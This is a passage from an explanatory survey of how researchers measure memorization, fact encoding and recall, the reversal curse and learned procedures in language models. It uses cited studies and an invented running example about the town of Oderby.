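The most direct way to reduce the computation is to train fewer models. *TRAP* (2026), a paper on reducing the memorization of private data, splits a dataset in half and trains one model on each half, so each document is in only one model's training data. If the models are otherwise trained the same way, the difference between them is an unbiased estimate of the document's effect, meaning it would be right on average over many splits. The estimate from a single pair is noisy, however, because the models also differ in the rest of their data and in the randomness of training.

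Other methods estimate influence from a single model. Training on an example pushes the model's weights in some direction. If training on the correct answer to a question would push them in much the same direction, the example probably made that answer more likely. Researchers have used these estimates, called influence functions, to study reasoning as well as facts. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, scaled up the approach to a model with 8 billion weights and a corpus of 160 billion tokens.

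Researchers looked for the training passages behind simple facts, such as the country Carleton College is in. An ordinary keyword search was better at finding passages that stated the fact. Their method was better at finding passages that made the model more likely to answer correctly after one extra training step on them. Some of these passages contained only related names or similar kinds of facts. As models grew and trained on more text, the influential passages increasingly overlapped with those that stated the fact.

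This is good evidence that the passage stating an answer need not be the one that affects the model most. But the extra training step measures the effect of seeing a passage again, rather than what the model would lack if it had never seen it. If the model already knows a fact well, training again on the passage it learned the fact from may add very little.

#### Comparing a suffix with its usual probability

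Other substitutes measure memorization of a document, not its influence on other texts. The prior-aware metric that Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026) propose in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* needs no retraining. It compares the probability of a suffix after its own prefix with its average probability after prefixes drawn at random from the training data:

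> ratio = P(suffix | its own prefix) / average P(suffix | random prefix)

Their example is "The murder was committed by John Doe". A model may complete this correctly because "John Doe" is a common name for an unknown person. In that case the name will also be fairly likely after other prefixes, so the ratio will be low. A rare name that is likely only after its own prefix has a high ratio. To count as memorized, a passage needs both a high ratio and a probability high enough that someone could realistically extract it.

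Tiwari and colleagues compared this metric with counterfactual memorization on 50 passages, retraining a small model without each one. The two scores correlated at 0.71. They then applied it to the largest models in two families, OPT and Llama. Between 55% and 90% of the passages that passed an ordinary extraction test failed theirs. The share was highest for short suffixes made up of names, many of them names of well-known people and places.

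The ratio helps filter out names like "John Doe", but not every kind of predictable text. The numbers 51 to 100 are very unlikely after a random prefix and almost certain after the numbers 1 to 50, so they would have a very large ratio even if the model had never seen that list.

Failing the test doesn't prove that a passage wasn't memorized, either. In one set of passages with 50-token suffixes, about 40% counted as common. Yet Cooper and colleagues found that a model almost never completed 50 tokens of unseen Wikipedia text. A suffix that long may be common because the corpus contains many copies, from which the model may have memorized it.

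#### The best a model could do without the text

Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025) raise a different objection to counterfactual memorization in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*. When a model trains on the same data many times, its predictions of unseen text first improve and then get worse, because it fits its training examples too closely. If an experimenter compares models late in training, the models trained without x may do badly on x partly because of this decline, which the formula counts as memorization by the models trained with x.

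Their alternative, contextual memorization, uses the best performance on x that a model trained without x reaches at any point. They measure performance by loss, a number that is lower when the predictions are better:

> contextual score = (lowest loss without x − current loss with x) / lowest loss without x

Suppose the loss without x falls to 1.0 and later rises to 1.6, at which point the loss with x is 0.5. The contextual score is (1.0 − 0.5) / 1.0, or 0.50. The counterfactual score, calculated by comparing the two models at the same moment, is (1.6 − 0.5) / 1.6, or 0.69. The contextual score is never higher than the counterfactual score calculated this way.

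The objection matters for the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, whose models were trained on the same data 60 times. Accuracy on unseen text began to fall after about five passes, and this decline probably explains some of the measured differences. The problem is smaller for large models, which are usually trained on most of their data far fewer times.

Ghosh and colleagues tested their measure mainly by training existing models on artificial languages with known grammars. Frequent strings did not have higher contextual scores than rare ones, because a model could learn the parts of a frequent string from other strings. Computing an exact contextual score still requires retraining the model without x. To avoid this, they used the loss on an unseen string about as frequent in the language as x, which predicted the retrained model's loss on x well. This is harder with ordinary text, because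 nobody knows the true frequency of a news article, and two articles of similar frequency may not be equally easy to learn.

#### Searching the corpus

If the training corpus is public, anyone can also search it for the words in a model's answer. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this for the OLMo models, searching 4.6 trillion tokens in about 4.5 seconds. Its index sorts every position in the corpus by the text that follows, much as a dictionary sorts words. The tool finds the longest exact matches for each answer, keeps those that are long and contain unusual words, and shows documents that contain them.

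In one example, an OLMo model correctly solved a math competition problem, and the tool found one line of the calculation word for word in the training data. The model may have learned the calculation from that document, or it may have learned it from thousands of similar documents and would have written the same line without that one. The developers warn users not to treat the matches as causes of the output.

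Exact search can also miss the true source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables and functions. OLMoTrace worked well on very short snippets, but on those longer than 15 tokens it was much worse than a competing method at ranking the true source first. The new names broke the match into short fragments that also occurred in many unrelated programs.

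### Information about the dataset and about the pattern

Morris and colleagues measure memorization in bits. A passage to which a model assigns probability P takes about −log₂ P bits to encode, so better prediction means fewer bits. They compare the trained model with a reference model that represents knowledge of the general pattern. If encoding the Oderby notice takes 100 bits with the reference model and only 30 with the trained model, the trained model holds 70 bits of information about the notice that the general pattern doesn't supply. They call this information "unintended memorization" and use "generalization" for information about the general pattern.

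For example, a corpus might contain the question "What is 2¹⁰⁰?" with its 31-digit answer. A model that can do the arithmetic can work out the answer without having stored it. If the reference model can do this, it already gives the answer a high probability, so little or none of the answer counts as unintended memorization.

Morris and colleagues describe counterfactual memorization as a version of their measure in which the reference model comes from the same family as the trained model. In their experiments on ordinary text, however, the reference models had been trained on a larger dataset that included the passages under test. If a reference model has memorized a passage, the measure understates how much of it the trained model has memorized. The models that Zhang and colleagues trained without x don't have this problem unless the training data contains other copies of x.

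Morris and colleagues estimated that a model can memorize 3.6 bits per weight. They used random data, so the estimate covers only unintended memorization. At that rate, a model with 8 billion weights could memorize 28.8 billion bits, or about 3.6 gigabytes. But they measured capacity only on models with about 100,000 to 20 million weights, so applying the estimate to 8 billion weights extrapolates by a factor of at least 400. They also trained models with up to 1.5 billion weights, but used them to test predictions about how easily someone can tell whether a passage was in the training data.

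The balance between memorization and generalization depends on the size of the dataset. When Morris and colleagues trained small models on ordinary text, the models stored details of individual passages until they approached their capacity. As the dataset grew beyond that point, they relied increasingly on general patterns. Models trained on the largest, carefully deduplicated datasets completed training passages hardly more often than unseen ones.

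### Limiting the difference in advance

All these methods wait until after training to measure how much a document changed the model. Differential privacy instead sets a limit, before training starts, on how much any one record can change the result. Zhang and colleagues note that it concerns the same difference between training with and without an example, but in the worst case rather than on average.

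In the standard definition, a training method is differentially private if, for every possible dataset, every record and every set of outcomes,

> P(outcome with the record) ≤ e^ε × P(outcome without the record) + δ

and the same holds with "with" and "without" swapped. The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the limit, and a smaller ε means stronger privacy. The number δ (delta) is a small allowance for cases in which the limit fails.

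Suppose that δ is zero and that models trained without the Oderby notice would produce Marn's phone number once in a million attempts. Adding the notice could raise that rate to at most 2.7 in a million if ε is 1, but to almost 3,000 in a million if ε is 8. A claim that a model is "differentially private" therefore means little without the value of ε.

The same limit applies to counterfactual memorization if each document is one record. With an ε of 0.1, adding the notice could raise an average accuracy of 30% to no more than about 33%, because e^0.1 is about 1.105. The score would be at most about 0.03, compared with 0.60 in the original example. The limit covers one record at a time, so it may not protect information that appears in many records.

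This protection can make a model less accurate. Feldman explains why with the example of a dataset that contains many common kinds of image and a long tail of rare ones. If a kind appears only once, the data doesn't show whether it will appear again. A classifier that doesn't memorize these single examples will fail on the kinds that do recur. In a simplified model with 50,000 examples and 50,000 possible kinds, about 17% of the examples are the only one of their kind, and failing to fit them raises the error rate about 7 percentage points above the best possible.

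Feldman cites a 2017 experiment in which differentially private training reduced accuracy on photographs of house numbers from 92.8% to 82.7%. On handwritten digits, a much easier task, accuracy fell only from 99.2% to 98%. Feldman's theory also predicts that accuracy will drop most for groups that are rare in the data, because the model has fewer other examples of them to learn from.

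## When does a model know a fact?

A single answer can't show whether a model knows a fact. A correct answer about where Ilse Marn was born may be only a guess. A wrong answer may mean that the model never learned the birthplace, or that it learned it but failed to retrieve it for that particular question.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, test each fact with several questions and take several answers to each. They treat a fact as a statement that links two things: a subject, which comes first in the source text, and an object, which comes later. A direct question asks for the object, and a reverse question asks for the subject. The grade of a question q is the share of the model's answers that are right, leaving out answers too vague to judge:

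> g(q) = correct answers / (correct answers + incorrect answers)

They then define two conditions:

A model encodes a fact if g(q) > 0.5 for at least one question that recreates the context in which the fact appeared. It knows the fact if g(q) > 0.5 for every question about it, across different wordings and in both directions.

Each fact has two encoding questions, neither of which contains the answer. The first gives the model the source text up to the object and lets it continue. The second adds a direct question after the same text, because a chat model may continue an unfinished sentence in some other reasonable way.

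The first condition uses "at least one" because it concerns whether the information is in the weights. One success in a helpful context shows that it is, even if the model fails with another prompt. The second uses "every" because it concerns whether people can rely on the model. Someone who knows where Marn was born can answer however the question is worded.

A tester might get these results for Marn's birthplace, with eight answers to each question:

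| Question | What it tests | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| "The new town clerk of Oderby is Ilse Marn, who was born in" | Encoding | 7 of 8 |
| The same text, then "Where was she born?" | Encoding | 8 of 8 |
| "What is the birthplace of the town clerk Ilse Marn?" | Knowledge, direct | 6 of 8 |
| "Where does Ilse Marn, the clerk, come from?" | Knowledge, direct | 5 of 8 |
| "Which town clerk was born in Hestrel?" | Knowledge, reverse | 4 of 8 |
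| "Who's the town clerk that comes from Hestrel?" | Knowledge, reverse | 1 of 8 |

This model encodes the birthplace but doesn't know it. Even the fifth question counts as a failure, because four out of eight is not more than half.

Reverse questions are hard to write. "Who was born in Hestrel?" would be unfair because many people may have been born there. "Which town clerk of Oderby was born in Hestrel?" is too easy because a model could answer it by recalling only who the clerk is. One example from Calderon and colleagues is also too easy. It asks which film directed by Paola Cortellesi premiered at the 18th Rome Film Festival, and a model that can recall her films might answer correctly without any knowledge of the festival.

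### Encoded but not recalled

Calderon and colleagues built a test called WikiProfile from 2,150 facts in the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia pages. One fact is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of another band. Each fact has ten questions: the two for encoding, four for knowledge, and multiple-choice versions of those four. Calderon and colleagues put the questions to 13 models and took eight answers to each question, with and without reasoning steps (text that a model generates before its final answer). They always tested encoding without reasoning steps, since a model might use them to work out an answer that it hadn't stored.

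| Share of facts (%) | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded, and known without reasoning steps | 72.2 | 61.6 | 36.2 | 0.9 |
| Encoded, but known only with reasoning steps | 14.9 | 21.5 | 8.6 | 0.5 |
| Encoded, but not known even with them | 10.9 | 12.2 | 31.6 | 13.0 |
| Not encoded, but known with reasoning steps | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Neither encoded nor known | 1.6 | 4.0 | 23.1 | 85.2 |

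GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models, which were among the strongest at the time, encoded 95 to 98% of the facts. Without reasoning steps, such models still failed to recall 25 to 33% of them. In the Gemma family, a larger model encoded far more facts than a smaller one, but it also had a larger share of facts that it had encoded but couldn't recall.

Part of the gap between encoding and knowledge follows from the definitions. A model encodes a fact if it passes at least one of two questions, but knows it only if it passes all four. If it had an independent 90% chance of passing each question, it would encode 99% of facts and know only 66%. Questions about the same fact aren't independent, so the real effect is smaller. It is fairer to look at one direction at a time. GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it had encoded, and both reverse questions for 74%. It therefore failed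 at least one direct question for about 17% of encoded facts, even though those questions ran in the same direction as the source. That is a substantial recall problem, but about half as large as the 35% of encoded facts that it didn't know by the full definition.

Wording seems to matter less than direction. Calderon and colleagues compared success rates for formal and conversational wordings in 104 statistical tests and found no significant difference. But these tests compare overall rates, so a model could still miss some facts in one wording and different facts in the other.

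### Does completing a sentence show that the fact was stored?

The encoding questions supply about 100 words of context, which may contain enough clues for a model to infer the answer. To guard against this, Calderon and colleagues used a language model to select answers that were hard to guess and did not appear in the context. They also used web searches to find questions with more than one possible answer, and discarded a fact if any of its questions failed. They hand-checked 237 facts that included a question all four of their strongest models got wrong, and removed 43. When they raised the threshold from 0.5 to 0.99, the strongest models still encoded nearly all the facts.

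These precautions make lucky guesses an unlikely explanation, but they don't measure how often a model could confidently infer the right answer. Measuring that would require running the same completion task on comparable facts from after the model's training data ended. A 5% success rate on those facts would hardly change the 95 to 98% figures, but if the rate were 40%, much of what looks like encoding would be inference. The concern is greatest for the strongest models, since they are probably the best at using clues.

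A model might also complete the sentence by reproducing a paragraph it has memorized word for word. Calderon and colleagues accept this possibility and describe their approach as measuring encoding through memorization. That is reasonable for the weaker of their two conditions, which requires only that the model has stored the fact in some form.

The results may not extend far beyond Wikipedia, because its facts are relatively prominent and developers are likely to include it in their training data. A model that encodes 95% of Wikipedia's facts may encode very few facts that appear only in a small town's notices.

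### What helps a model recall a fact

With reasoning steps, models trained to use them recovered 40 to 65% of the facts they had encoded but didn't directly know, but only 5 to 20% of the facts they hadn't encoded. Calderon and colleagues conclude that reasoning steps mainly help a model retrieve what it has stored. If the steps mainly helped it deduce answers, encoding should matter less, and most of these questions involve only one fact, which leaves little to deduce. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a model that hasn't encoded a fact may also lack the related facts it would need to deduce it.

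Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, investigated why these steps help. They replaced the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. Accuracy rose from 20.6% with direct answering to 26.2% on one set of factual questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. A single "Let me think." helped less, so the model was using the extra tokens for computation even though they contained no reasoning.

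Genuine reasoning worked better than filler. Gekhman and colleagues took the related facts the model had mentioned while reasoning, removed any that gave away the answer, and put the rest into a prompt with reasoning turned off. This recovered most of the benefit of reasoning. For example, recalling which city a band came from might help a model recall where the band first played. However, the model was more likely to answer wrongly when its reasoning included invented facts.

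*Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models don't, by default, reason in the way that best helps them recall what they know, and that further training can improve this. A test that lets a model reason before answering can therefore still miss facts that the model has encoded.

A much smaller hint can also be enough. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, supplied only the first token of the correct answer and let the model continue. For answers at least two tokens long, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors in 16 open models. One objection is that the token gives information about the answer. Someone told that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" can guess Paris without knowing the fact.

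Sok and colleagues therefore gave four models a correct start and an incorrect one for each question, choosing pairs that suited the same type of answer and to which the model gave about equal probability. The models continued the correct start more confidently in 60 to 67% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. This is evidence of some stored knowledge, but the preference is small enough that many of the corrections could be educated guesses. Stronger evidence comes from a test without any hint, in which Llama 3.1 8B could reason and had 16 attempts at each question. It answered correctly at least once on 77% of the questions where the first token had corrected its error, compared with 59% of all the questions it had got wrong.

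### How a model acquires a fact

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) studied how models learn facts by resuming the pre-training of OLMo models from checkpoints and adding 120 passages about invented subjects, such as a government of Mars. They trained the models on a third of the passages once, a third ten times with the same wording, and a third ten times with different wordings, with 100 training steps between appearances.

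The model had 15 sentences to complete for each passage. Five came word for word from the passage, five were paraphrases, and five required the model to combine information from several sentences. After each training step, Chang and colleagues measured the probability the model assigned to the correct endings.

The probabilities jumped after each appearance of a passage and then declined. The jump was largest for the exact wording, smaller for paraphrases, and smallest for combinations of facts. When the model saw the passage in varied wordings, the difference between exact wording and paraphrase almost disappeared. Identical copies produced larger jumps than varied wordings on all three kinds of sentence, but the model also forgot what it learned from them faster, so the probabilities ended up at similar levels in both cases.

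The model forgot quickly at first, then more slowly. Each tenfold increase in training steps removed roughly the same share of the original gain. The model was slowest to forget combinations of facts, though it had also gained least on them. A model with 7 billion weights gained more from each appearance than one with 1 billion. How much text a model had already trained on made little difference to the gain.

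Chang and colleagues suggest that this creates a "learnability threshold". If a fact comes up again before the model has forgotten it, the gains accumulate until the model can produce the answer. If the gap between mentions is too long, the model loses each gain before the next mention, however long the training lasts. This would explain why models often fail to recall obscure facts, but they estimated the threshold from the forgetting curves instead of testing it directly. They also measured only probabilities, not whether the model produced the right answer. A notice could make "Hestrel" a hundred times more probable and still leave it less probable than the name of a larger town.

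In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) used a baseline to separate knowledge from guessing. They trained small models on biographies of invented people, then tested them on the same people with sentence patterns that hadn't appeared in those people's biographies. The baseline was the best possible score for a model that knew how common each birthplace or employer was but nothing about any individual, so a model could beat it only by learning about particular people.

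The models reached the baseline quickly and stayed there for a time almost proportional to the number of people. They then learned who was born where, and at the same time began to make confident predictions about people who weren't in the training data. A confident answer is therefore poor evidence that a model knows a fact. Further training on new people quickly damaged what the models had learned about the earlier ones.

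### Rare facts

How often the corpus mentions a fact strongly affects whether a model can answer questions about it. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of a question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about Dante's birthplace. As the number of these documents rose from 10 to 10,000, the accuracy of BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights, rose from 25% to above 55%. The counts were rough, because only about 60% of a sample of these documents contained anything relevant to the question.

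People who could consult the relevant text did best on questions about rare facts, which suggests that those questions are not inherently harder. Kandpal and colleagues also ran a counterfactual test of facts rather than individual documents. They retrained a model with 4.8 billion weights without any of the documents they had counted for a sample of questions. Accuracy on those questions fell, mainly where many documents had been removed.

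The trend across BLOOM models suggested that a model would need about a quadrillion weights to do well on rare facts. This estimate assumed that a model that fails to answer a question has not learned the fact. The WikiProfile results suggest that this assumption is often wrong for recent models. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most viewed fifth of Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least viewed fifth. Among the facts it had encoded, it could directly recall 84.6% of the popular ones and 63.3% of the rare ones. Reasoning steps helped more with the rare facts, adding 20.1 points compared with 11.3 for the popular ones.

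However, the two studies measure rarity differently. Calderon and colleagues used page views, and even their rarest facts came from Wikipedia, while Kandpal and colleagues included facts with fewer than ten relevant documents. It is quite possible that strong models have encoded most moderately obscure facts but have trouble recalling them, and that they never retain facts that appear only once or twice.

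### The reversal curse

A model that has learned a fact in one direction often can't recall it in the other. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on statements about invented celebrities, with 30 paraphrases of each. Some statements put the name first ("Daphne Barrington is the director of…") and others put the description first.

When questions followed the order used in training, the model supplied the correct name 96.7% of the time and the correct description 50% of the time. When the order was reversed, its accuracy was about zero. The model gave the correct name no higher probability than a random name from the same data, so there was no sign of partial learning. More data didn't help, and neither did adding other facts stated in both orders.

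Berglund and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-4. On a set of questions about celebrities, it could name the celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent's name, it could identify the celebrity only 33% of the time. For instance, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but couldn't say who her son is. This comparison is less controlled, because the training data isn't public and probably contains fewer sentences that mention the parent first.

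Models easily infer that B is A when "A is B" is in the prompt, so the problem probably comes from the way they are trained rather than from a lack of logic. Training on the sentence "Ilse Marn was born in Hestrel" makes a model better at predicting "Hestrel" after "Ilse Marn", but doesn't require it to predict "Ilse Marn" after "Hestrel". In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) compared several training methods and found that reversal worked only when training also made the model predict the item named first.

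The reversal curse is therefore not a fixed limit on language models. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) raised the success rate of a model with a billion weights on reversal tasks from near zero to 50% by changing the fine-tuning data. Large corpora also state many facts in both orders. This probably explains why GPT-5 did only about 9 points worse on reverse questions in WikiProfile, while fine-tuned models trained on only one order failed completely.

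### Recognizing the answer

The reversal curse looks quite different in multiple-choice tests. In *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned six chat models on the same kind of invented facts. They asked each question first without answer options, scoring the response by how many of the right words it contained, and then with four options, where guessing would score 25%.

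| Order in training | Question asks for | Open question | Four options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | Description | 92–97% | 65–75% |
| Name, then description | Name | 0–4% | 65–78% |
| Description, then name | Description | 5–11% | 24–28% |
| Description, then name | Name | 85–94% | 22–31% |

Models trained with the name before the description could almost never produce the name when asked an open question, but could usually pick it from a list. They had learned a link between the name and the description that the open question did not reveal. Models trained with the description first answered open questions about the name very well, but did little better than chance at picking it from a list.

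Lin and colleagues attribute this to how the models approach a question. When told to write down the most relevant fact before choosing, the models usually started from a name. If they had learned only to go from description to name, they recalled nothing useful this way. One model confidently attributed a symphony to the wrong person on the list, though it had trained on a sentence naming the right one. A model can therefore get a multiple-choice question wrong even when it can state the fact in answer to an open question.

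When the questions in WikiProfile were multiple-choice, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones, and they were easier for nine of the 13 models. Calderon and colleagues conclude that models learn the link in both directions and that the reversal curse is a failure of recall. This is plausible for models trained on large corpora, but the results for training text that puts the description first show that recognition also depends on how the text presents the fact.

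A model usually needs less training to recognize a correct answer than to recall it. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) fine-tuned eight models on 150 invented facts, including a cure for an invented disease. The models learned to judge whether a proposed answer was right before they could give the answer themselves. When training moved on to unrelated facts, they lost the ability to produce the answers much faster than the ability to recognize them. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 showed the same pattern for real stock prices and basketball scores. With little coverage they could do neither, with more they could only recognize the answer, and with the most they could do both. A good score on a multiple-choice test, including the tests researchers use for hazardous knowledge, is therefore weaker evidence of usable knowledge than correct answers to open questions.

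A model can also continue to recognize a fact that is no longer true. When Davidson and colleagues changed the answer to an invented fact and trained models on the new version, the models gave the new answer to open questions but accepted both versions as correct. If Oderby later appointed another clerk, a model trained on the second notice might name the new clerk when asked, but still accept the statement that the clerk is Ilse Marn.

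## When has a model learned a procedure and not only its examples?

A model may be able to recall every fact in the Oderby notice and still be unable to use the town's calendar. The notice includes one worked example, 4 May 1950, which fell in town year 239. Since a question about that date tests recall, we can test skill, meaning a procedure the model can apply to new instances, by asking about a date that appears nowhere in the training data.

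A new date isn't always a demanding test. A model that has learned only to subtract 1711 will be right for every date from March to December, about 84% of the year. A tester who picks dates at random might conclude that the model has learned the rule imperfectly, when it has learned a different rule and follows it perfectly. Dates on either side of the boundary are more informative. For example, 28 February 1800 fell in town year 88, and 1 March 1800 in town year 89.

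Testers can also change more than the date:

| What changes | Question | Answer | What a failure might mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | In which town year did 17 October 1888 fall? | 177 | The model stored only the worked example |
| Names and wording | Tomas Reck of Oderby married on 6 June 1820. Which town year was that? | 109 | The model can use the rule only in a context like the notice |
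| Length | An Oderby lease began on 3 February 1840 and ran for 60 years, and its renewal ran for 25 more. In which town year did the renewal end? | 213 | The model can convert a date but can't combine this with other steps |
| Rule | If the mill had opened on 1 June 1750, in which town year would 10 April 1900 fall? | 150 | The model learned two numbers and a condition, but not why they work |

A model that passes the first three tests and fails the last has a real but narrow skill. A claim about skill should therefore include the kinds of new case tested. Written questions like these also don't test practical abilities, such as laboratory work.

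The tester has to be sure that the answers weren't in the training data. This is easy for questions about an invented town, but much harder for ordinary arithmetic or programming exercises, because so many of them are on the web.

### Altered problems

If a model may have seen a problem before, testers can alter the problem and check whether the model still solves it. Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026) did this in *Learned or Memorized?* with eight open models for programming and 19 sets of test problems. They paraphrased the instructions or replaced variable names with random ones, in five steps of increasing strength. These changes don't affect what a correct answer has to do. They measured sensitivity, the largest drop in performance between one step and the next. They expected a model to fail abruptly on altered versions of problems it had memorized, and to perform better where it had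 learned the procedure.

The model StarCoder had a sensitivity of about 0.8 on APPS, a set of programming problems, far above its scores on other sets. Its training data included APPS, so it may have memorized the problems. But the data also included CodeContest, another of the sets, and StarCoder was less sensitive there.

Researchers often suspect that two other sets, Defects4J (bugs from Java projects) and CVEFixes (security flaws and their repairs), have leaked into training data. Sensitivity was only 0.2 to 0.4 on Defects4J and below 0.1 on CVEFixes. Djiré and colleagues suggest that the models may have generalized from this material. They also suggest that a model trained on very many copies of a problem may learn to tolerate small changes to it without being able to solve different problems of the same type.

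High sensitivity to rewording is also ambiguous. The model may have memorized specific examples, or it may know too little about the subject, and it is hard to tell which without access to the training data. Low sensitivity means little unless accuracy is high, because a model that fails every version of a problem also gets a low sensitivity score.

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, avoided much of this uncertainty by training models on puzzles they had generated themselves. In a Knights and Knaves puzzle, knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and the solver works out who is which. Suppose Ana says "Ben is a knave" and Ben says "We are both knights." If Ben were telling the truth, Ana would be a knight who had lied, so Ben must be a knave and Ana a knight. If Ben instead says "One of us is a knight and the other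 is a knave," then Ana is the knave and Ben the knight. A model that had only memorized the answer to the first puzzle would get the second wrong, although the same kind of reasoning solves both.

A program can generate new puzzles almost without limit. With eight people, there are about 10²⁴ puzzles of the type that Xie and colleagues used. To measure memorization, they altered each puzzle so that its solution changed but its difficulty stayed about the same, and calculated:

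> memorization score = (puzzles solved − puzzles solved both before and after the alteration) / all puzzles

If a model solves 90 of 100 puzzles and still solves 40 of those 90 after the alteration, its score is (90 − 40) / 100, or 0.50. A model that solves nothing scores zero, so a low score is evidence of reasoning only if accuracy is high.

Xie and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o mini on puzzles involving two to eight people, using up to 1,000 puzzles for each number of people. GPT-4o mini solved nearly all of its training puzzles. Memorization scores reached about 0.5 on the eight-person training puzzles. Changing what someone in a puzzle said caused more failures than changing people's names or the order of their statements, so a test that alters only the wording can miss memorization.

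Changing a rule can also make a model seem to have learned less than it has. When Xie and colleagues changed the rules so that knights lie and knaves tell the truth, the models' accuracy fell almost to zero. They suggest that the models' association of knights with honesty overrode the new definition. If so, the models may have reasoned correctly from the wrong premise.

Despite this memorization, the models also improved at puzzles they had never seen. Training on puzzles of one size generally raised accuracy on other sizes. In a larger experiment, GPT-4o mini was trained on 10,000 eight-person puzzles with final answers but no reasoning steps. It then solved 52% of new eight-person puzzles, compared with almost none before training and a 1 in 256 chance of guessing each one correctly.

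Llama 3 8B improved even when every answer it trained on was wrong about at least one person. Memorizing these answers couldn't have produced correct solutions, but most were still right about some of the people, which may have been enough to learn from. GPT-4o mini did not improve when all its training answers were wrong, but it did when no more than half were. A high memorization score therefore shows that a model solved some puzzles in a way that did not carry over to close variants, not that it lacks the skill.

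### Memory and procedure in the same model

A model can hold both a memorized answer and a working procedure for the same problem. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on 40,000 sums of two four-digit numbers, 5% of which had false answers, such as 6108 instead of 7564 for 3536 + 4028. Every digit of a false answer was wrong, so a model could produce it only by memorizing it.

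The model first learned to add. About 4,000 steps into training, it gave the correct answers even to the sums that had false answers in the training data, although it had never seen those correct answers. It began to memorize the false answers only after about 5,000 steps. By the end, it reproduced them almost perfectly and was still almost perfectly accurate on new sums.

To see how the model managed both, Du and colleagues translated its internal state at each of its four layers into a prediction for the first digit of the answer. On the sums with false answers, the state at the second-to-last layer gave the correct digit about half the time and the memorized one about 10% of the time. At the last layer, the memorized digit had almost completely replaced the correct one, so the model was still adding the numbers and then overriding the result.

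Du and colleagues then restored the activity of the model's feed-forward layers to what it had been before the model memorized the false answers. This sharply reduced recall of the false answers but hardly affected performance on new sums.

A second experiment tested whether memorized answers depend on the general procedure. The models answered questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?", which require finding Adam's mentor first. If a model had memorized a false answer to the whole question independently of the procedure, it shouldn't need to know who the mentor is to recall that answer. But when Du and colleagues removed information about the mentor from the models' internal state, the models also became worse at recalling the false answers. This is good evidence that memorization in these models reused parts of the procedure. The models had only four to eight layers, and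 larger ones may work differently.

So a wrong answer doesn't always mean the model can't do the task. If the Oderby notice had misprinted the town year in its one example, a model might repeat the misprint and still convert every other date correctly.

### Grokking

Other small networks memorize their examples long before they learn the rule. Power and colleagues described this delayed generalization in 2022 and called it grokking. Researchers usually study it with modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. If the numbers run from 0 to 112, then 70 + 60 is 17, because 130 is 17 more than 113.

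There are 12,769 such sums. An experimenter can train a network on half of them and test it on the rest. A network that only stores its training examples has to guess at the others and will get fewer than 1% of them right, whereas one that has learned the rule will get nearly all of them. In grokking, accuracy on the training half rises to almost 100% first. Accuracy on the other half stays low, sometimes for a very long time, and then rises too.

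In 2023 Nanda and colleagues worked out how a network that had grokked modular addition did the sums. It represented numbers as rotations around circles and added two numbers by combining their rotations. A full turn returns to the starting point, just as modular sums wrap around to zero. The parts of the network that did this began to form before accuracy on the unseen sums improved, so a test at that stage would have missed the skill the network was developing.

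A network that already gets every training example right can still go on to learn a general rule. One explanation, from Varma and colleagues in 2023, is weight decay, a common feature of training that continually shrinks the weights. The network memorizes the answers faster than it learns the rule, but the rule can produce the same answers with smaller weights, so weight decay gradually shifts the network towards the rule.

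*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* treats learning the rule and memorizing the examples as a race. Its experiments, mostly on modular division, measured how long networks of each size took to learn the rule and how long they took to memorize random answers containing as much information as the training data. The smallest networks learned neither the examples nor the rule. Somewhat larger ones learned the rule with no delay, even when they had room to store every example. Only still larger networks grokked, meaning that they memorized the examples first and learned the rule later.

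This seems to be because extra capacity speeds up memorization more than it speeds up learning the rule. According to a formula fitted to the results, a network needs about 37 passes to memorize a dataset that would fill a tenth of its capacity, but about 3,100 passes if the dataset would fill half. Across ten versions of the task, the network size at which memorization became faster than learning the rule predicted very well which versions needed larger networks for consistent grokking. It predicted the exact size less accurately, since grokking typically began in networks about 32% smaller than predicted.

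The same idea fits the addition experiment of Du and colleagues. The correct sums shared a rule that the model could learn quickly, while it had to memorize each false answer separately. But applying these results to a large language model would be risky. The networks in the grokking experiments had two layers, learned a single task and saw the same examples many times. A language model learns many tasks at once and sees most of its corpus only a few times, so it may have grokked one procedure while still memorizing examples of another.

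### Which documents teach a procedure?

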